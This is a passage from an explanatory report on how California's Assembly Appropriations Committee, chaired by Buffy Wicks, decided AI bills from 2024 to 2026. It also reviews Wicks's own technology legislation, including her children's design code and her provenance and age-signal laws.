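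The largest developers offer their models throughout the United States, so most of them will probably have to hire auditors for Illinois anyway. The August 29 decision may therefore save these companies little, but SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no right to see what the auditors find.

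## Other AI bills and Buffy Wicks's technology legislation

Between 2024 and 2026, the committee also decided dozens of narrower AI bills, on subjects ranging from chatbots to election ads. These decisions help show whether its changes to SB 1047 and SB 53 were unusual. Wicks's own technology bills are separate evidence, because she chose the policy in them herself.

### The bills of 2024

The committee decided the bills in this table on August 15, 2024, the day it passed SB 1047. *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024) lists the outcomes, and the changes come from CalMatters's transcript of what Wicks read out.

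| Bill | What it would have done | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (Becker) | Make large providers of generative AI offer a free detection tool and mark the images, audio and video their systems produce | Passed, with a later start |
| SB 896 (Dodd) | Make state agencies tell people when generative AI is communicating with them, and study its risks | Passed, with a narrower scope |
| SB 892 (Padilla) | Set standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys, and ban contracts that don't meet them | Passed, with the contract ban delayed |
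| SB 926 (Wahab) | Make it a crime to distribute realistic computer-generated sexual images of people without their consent | Passed, with an exemption for minors |
| SB 1120 (Becker) | Stop health insurers from letting AI alone decide that care is medically unnecessary | Passed unchanged |
| SB 1288 (Becker) | Create a working group on AI in public schools | Passed unchanged |
| SB 893 (Padilla) | Create a state hub for AI research | Held |
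| SB 933 (Wahab) | Extend the law on child sexual abuse images to AI-generated ones | Held |

Newsom vetoed SB 892 and signed the other five bills that passed.

Both held bills overlapped with other bills. SB 1047 still included a plan for CalCompute, which would also have supported AI research. In May, the committee had already passed AB 1831, another bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

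The working group on schools is a similar case. In May, the committee held AB 2652, which would have created much the same group as SB 1288, a bill it passed without changes three months later. The two groups would presumably have cost about the same, so cost alone doesn't explain why the committee held one bill and passed the other. It may have wanted to keep only one of them.

The May 2024 hearing was Wicks's first suspense hearing as chair. She called the budget the worst she had seen in her time in the Legislature, and the committee sent 436 of 668 bills to the floor, according to CalMatters. One of them, AB 2930, would have required companies and government agencies to check automated decision tools for discrimination. The committee let agencies, but not companies, comply in stages, which spread out the government's costs.

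The committee amended AB 2655, which required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes. The amendments limited who could ask a court to enforce the bill and drew a clearer line between what platforms had to block and what they had to label. Neither change is obviously related to the state budget.

Three other AI bills passed unchanged: AB 2602 on contracts for digital replicas of performers, AB 2839 on deceptive election content, and AB 2355 on disclosing the use of AI in political ads. The committee held AB 3204, which would have made companies that train AI on personal data register with the state.

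### The bills of 2025

AB 1405, a bill to register and regulate AI auditors, passed the committee without changes in May 2025 (Assembly Appropriations Committee, *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File*, 2025). Three months later, the committee removed the audit requirement from SB 53. The committee therefore did not object to AI auditing in general, although regulating auditors burdens developers much less than making them hire one.

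The committee also passed AB 1018, a new bill on automated decision systems by AB 2930's author, and AB 979, which called for a state guide to AI cybersecurity. It did not change either bill.

AB 1064, on AI products for children, also changed substantially at the same hearing. The bill would have created a state board to set standards for these products, but author's amendments replaced the board with rules for chatbots and systems that collect children's data. Like the removal of the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, this spared the state the cost of a new body but would still have imposed new rules on companies. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 that October.

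On August 29, 2025, when the committee amended SB 53, it also reached these decisions, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee:

- SB 243 passed unchanged. It required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to tell users they were talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Newsom signed it.
- SB 7, on automated decisions at work, lost the process that would have let workers appeal those decisions. The committee also narrowed employers' other duties and added an exemption for workplaces with collective bargaining agreements. Newsom vetoed the bill.
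- The committee held SB 69, which would have created an AI program at the Department of Justice.
- SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, became a two-year bill.

Overlap with another bill may also have been a reason the committee held SB 384, on pricing algorithms. The committee passed SB 295 on the same subject, with author's amendments that limited it to goods and commodities and exempted some insurers and credit reporting tools.

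Some amendments made a bill's duties more precise. SB 524 dealt with police reports written with AI, and its author's amendments specified that the police must keep the audit trail for as long as they keep the report.

### Foundation models and AI standards in 2026

Two bills decided in 2026 covered a subject close to that of SB 1047 and SB 53. In May, the committee held AB 2653, by Assemblymember Alex Lee, which Wicks announced as a "modern foundation models report", according to CalMatters. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Because AB 2653 called for a report, it was an easy bill to hold if money was tight.

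The other bill was SB 813, on AI standards, by Senator Jerry McNerney. As he introduced it in 2025, it would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. In August 2026, the committee passed an amended version on Democratic votes but sent it to the Rules Committee instead of straight to the floor, CalMatters reports. The bill then needed another committee's cooperation with less than three weeks left in the session. The only change Wicks announced was removing "contingency language", which usually means text that makes a bill depend on something else, such as funding or another bill.

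The committee held SB 833 at that hearing. As a two-year bill, it had already had an extra year, and it could not be carried over again because the session was ending. The committee also held a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a resolution to set up a working group on AI use, and a bill on health-related digital replicas.

The committee passed three other bills without amendments. In May, it passed AB 2564 on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices, and AB 2575 on AI in health care. In August, it passed SB 903 on AI in psychotherapy, with support from both Democrats and Republicans.

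### Chatbots and workplaces

The clearest difference over these two years is between bills on chatbots and bills on AI or surveillance at work.

| Hearing | Chatbots | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AB 489 passed; AB 1064 passed without its state board | AB 1221 held; AB 1331 narrowed |
| August 2025 | SB 243 passed | SB 7 narrowed |
| May 2026 | AB 1609, AB 1988 and AB 2023 passed | AB 1898 and AB 2027 held |
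| August 2026 | SB 300 and SB 1119 passed; SB 867 passed with a clearer definition of "toy" | SB 947 passed; SB 951 passed with clearer coverage of contractors and large employers |

All nine chatbot bills passed, and only AB 1064 changed much. Of the seven workplace bills, the committee held three and amended three. One of the amended bills, AB 1331, would have restricted surveillance of workers in private areas. The committee dropped its ban on surveillance in "other areas" where workers may be off duty, and allowed video cameras in break rooms and cafeterias under certain conditions.

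The state's finances could explain part of this. California's government is a very large employer, so a workplace rule that covers it will cost public money. An appeal process for automated decisions, for instance, needs staff to hear the appeals. But the state could have avoided that cost by exempting itself, and the changes to AB 1331 and SB 7 also relieved private employers.

Politics is a likely reason too. Workplace bills set unions against employers, both powerful in Sacramento, while few legislators want to vote against protecting children from chatbots. Some of the chatbot bills, including AB 1988 and SB 300, also had Republican support.

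The three amended workplace bills all passed "as amended", the wording Wicks also used for SB 53, while AB 1064 had author's amendments. "As amended" probably indicates committee amendments. If so, the committee itself insisted on lighter duties for employers.

The main exception is SB 947, which McNerney wrote after Newsom vetoed SB 7. Both bills dealt with automated decision systems. The committee does not weaken every bill of this kind, since it passed SB 947 unchanged.

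### How much the cost to the state explains

Cost explains the committee's decisions best when a bill would create new work for the state government. The committee held the proposals for the research hub, the Justice Department's AI program, the foundation models report and the 2026 working group. It also tends to remove state tasks from bills it passes. AB 222, on the energy use of data centers, advanced in May 2025 only after its author dropped a requirement that the Energy Commission adopt efficiency standards.

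SB 1288, which created a working group, and AB 979, which required state officials to write a guide, were exceptions and passed unchanged. AB 2545, a 2026 bill for a report on AI and labor data, also passed unchanged, at the same hearing where the committee held AB 2653. It is hard to say why the committee preferred AB 2545 without knowing what each report would have cost.

In opening remarks in August 2026, the chair gave two common reasons for holding bills. Some are "duplicative of current law", and some cost money that the state needs more elsewhere. The automated transcript assigns part of these remarks to another member. The first reason fits several of the overlapping bills, though some duplicated other pending bills rather than existing law.

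Neither reason explains the changes to SB 7, AB 1331 and AB 2655, which mostly affected what private parties had to do and who could sue them. The committee's treatment of SB 53 was therefore not unique. But the committee also passed, without amendment, some bills that set strict rules for companies, including SB 243 and SB 1120.

### Wicks's own technology bills

Wicks wrote her best-known technology law before she became chair. AB 2273, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, applied to online services that children were likely to use. Companies had to give children strong privacy settings by default and to assess the risks to children before offering a new product or feature. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation sponsored the bill.

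NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block the law on free speech grounds. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023, before it took effect. An appeals court later upheld the block on the law's risk assessment requirements but told the judge to reconsider the rest. In March 2025 she blocked the whole law again.

AB 886, the California Journalism Preservation Act, would have made the largest online platforms pay news publishers for using their work. It passed the Assembly in 2023 but never became law. In August 2024, Wicks announced a settlement under which Google and the state would together provide nearly $250 million over five years, partly for local news and partly for an AI program.

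Publishers' associations welcomed the money as a start. Journalists' unions called the deal a victory for Google, which avoided a legal duty to pay, and objected to using some of the money for AI that might replace reporters. In 2025, Newsom cut the state's first payment from $30 million to $10 million because of the budget.

Wicks's first major AI bill was AB 3211 in 2024. It would have required generative AI systems to include provenance data, a record of where content came from, in their output, and required large platforms to show that data to users. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported an amended version. The Assembly passed the bill without opposition, but the Senate never held a final vote on it.

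SB 942 covered some of the same subjects. While her own bill was still waiting in the Senate, Wicks announced as chair that SB 942 would advance, and it became law. In 2025 she wrote AB 853, which built on it. AB 853 requires large platforms to show users available provenance data starting in 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer a way to embed it starting in 2028. It also postponed SB 942's requirements from January to August 2026. Amendments by SB 942's author in Wicks's committee had already delayed them once.

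Her other major technology law of 2025, AB 1043, takes effect in January 2027. Someone setting up a device for a child will enter the child's age or birth date, and the operating system will tell apps the child's age group. The law doesn't require identification, so families won't have to give documents to every app, but a child who sets up the device alone can easily lie about their age. Google, Meta and OpenAI backed the bill. Developers of free operating systems such as Linux later complained that it also covered them.

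Newsom signed AB 853 and AB 1043 in October 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed AB 1949, Wicks's bill to strengthen privacy protections for people under 18.

### The chair's bills in her own committee

Wicks doesn't appear to step aside when the committee decides her bills. In May 2026, she read out the results for her own bills. Assemblymember Diane Papan read out the results for Wicks's bills in May 2024, but Papan was reading the whole last part of the list.

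All eleven of her bills passed that day, five of them on technology:

- AB 1856, on age signals, with author's amendments to clarify definitions and liability for shared services;
- AB 1946, on child sexual abuse material, after she dropped a requirement for regulations by the Attorney General;
- AB 2015, on navigation apps;
- AB 2023, on companion chatbots;
- AB 2246, on age-appropriate design, the subject of her blocked 2022 law.

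If Wicks's eleven bills had faced the usual odds on the suspense file, the chance of all of them passing would have been only about 1% to 4%. This suggests an advantage, but not necessarily an improper one. A chair knows better than anyone which provisions will get a bill held, and can remove them beforehand. In May 2024, the committee did hold one of her bills, AB 2808 on ticket sellers, while passing her other five.

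Her two roles sometimes overlap more directly. In 2025, she tied a ride-hailing bill to one of her own. In August 2026, when she announced that SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots, had passed, she asked that she and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan be added as joint authors.

### Her position on AI regulation

Wicks has talked much more about the budget than about AI policy at the suspense hearings, so her own bills and her votes for the final versions of SB 1047 and SB 53 are better evidence of her views on AI.

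Wicks has not consistently sided with the technology industry. The industry's trade group sued over her children's design code, and AB 886 could have cost Google a lot of money. But she has also been willing to settle with companies, and some of the largest supported her later bills on provenance and age signals. Supporters can see this as a way to pass laws that work in practice, while critics can see it as a sign that the companies had too much say in them.

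None of these bills deals with catastrophic risk, so they are weak evidence of her view of the audits in SB 53. But they suggest that she does not object in principle to regulating companies before their products cause harm, since AB 2273 would have required companies to assess the risks to children in advance.
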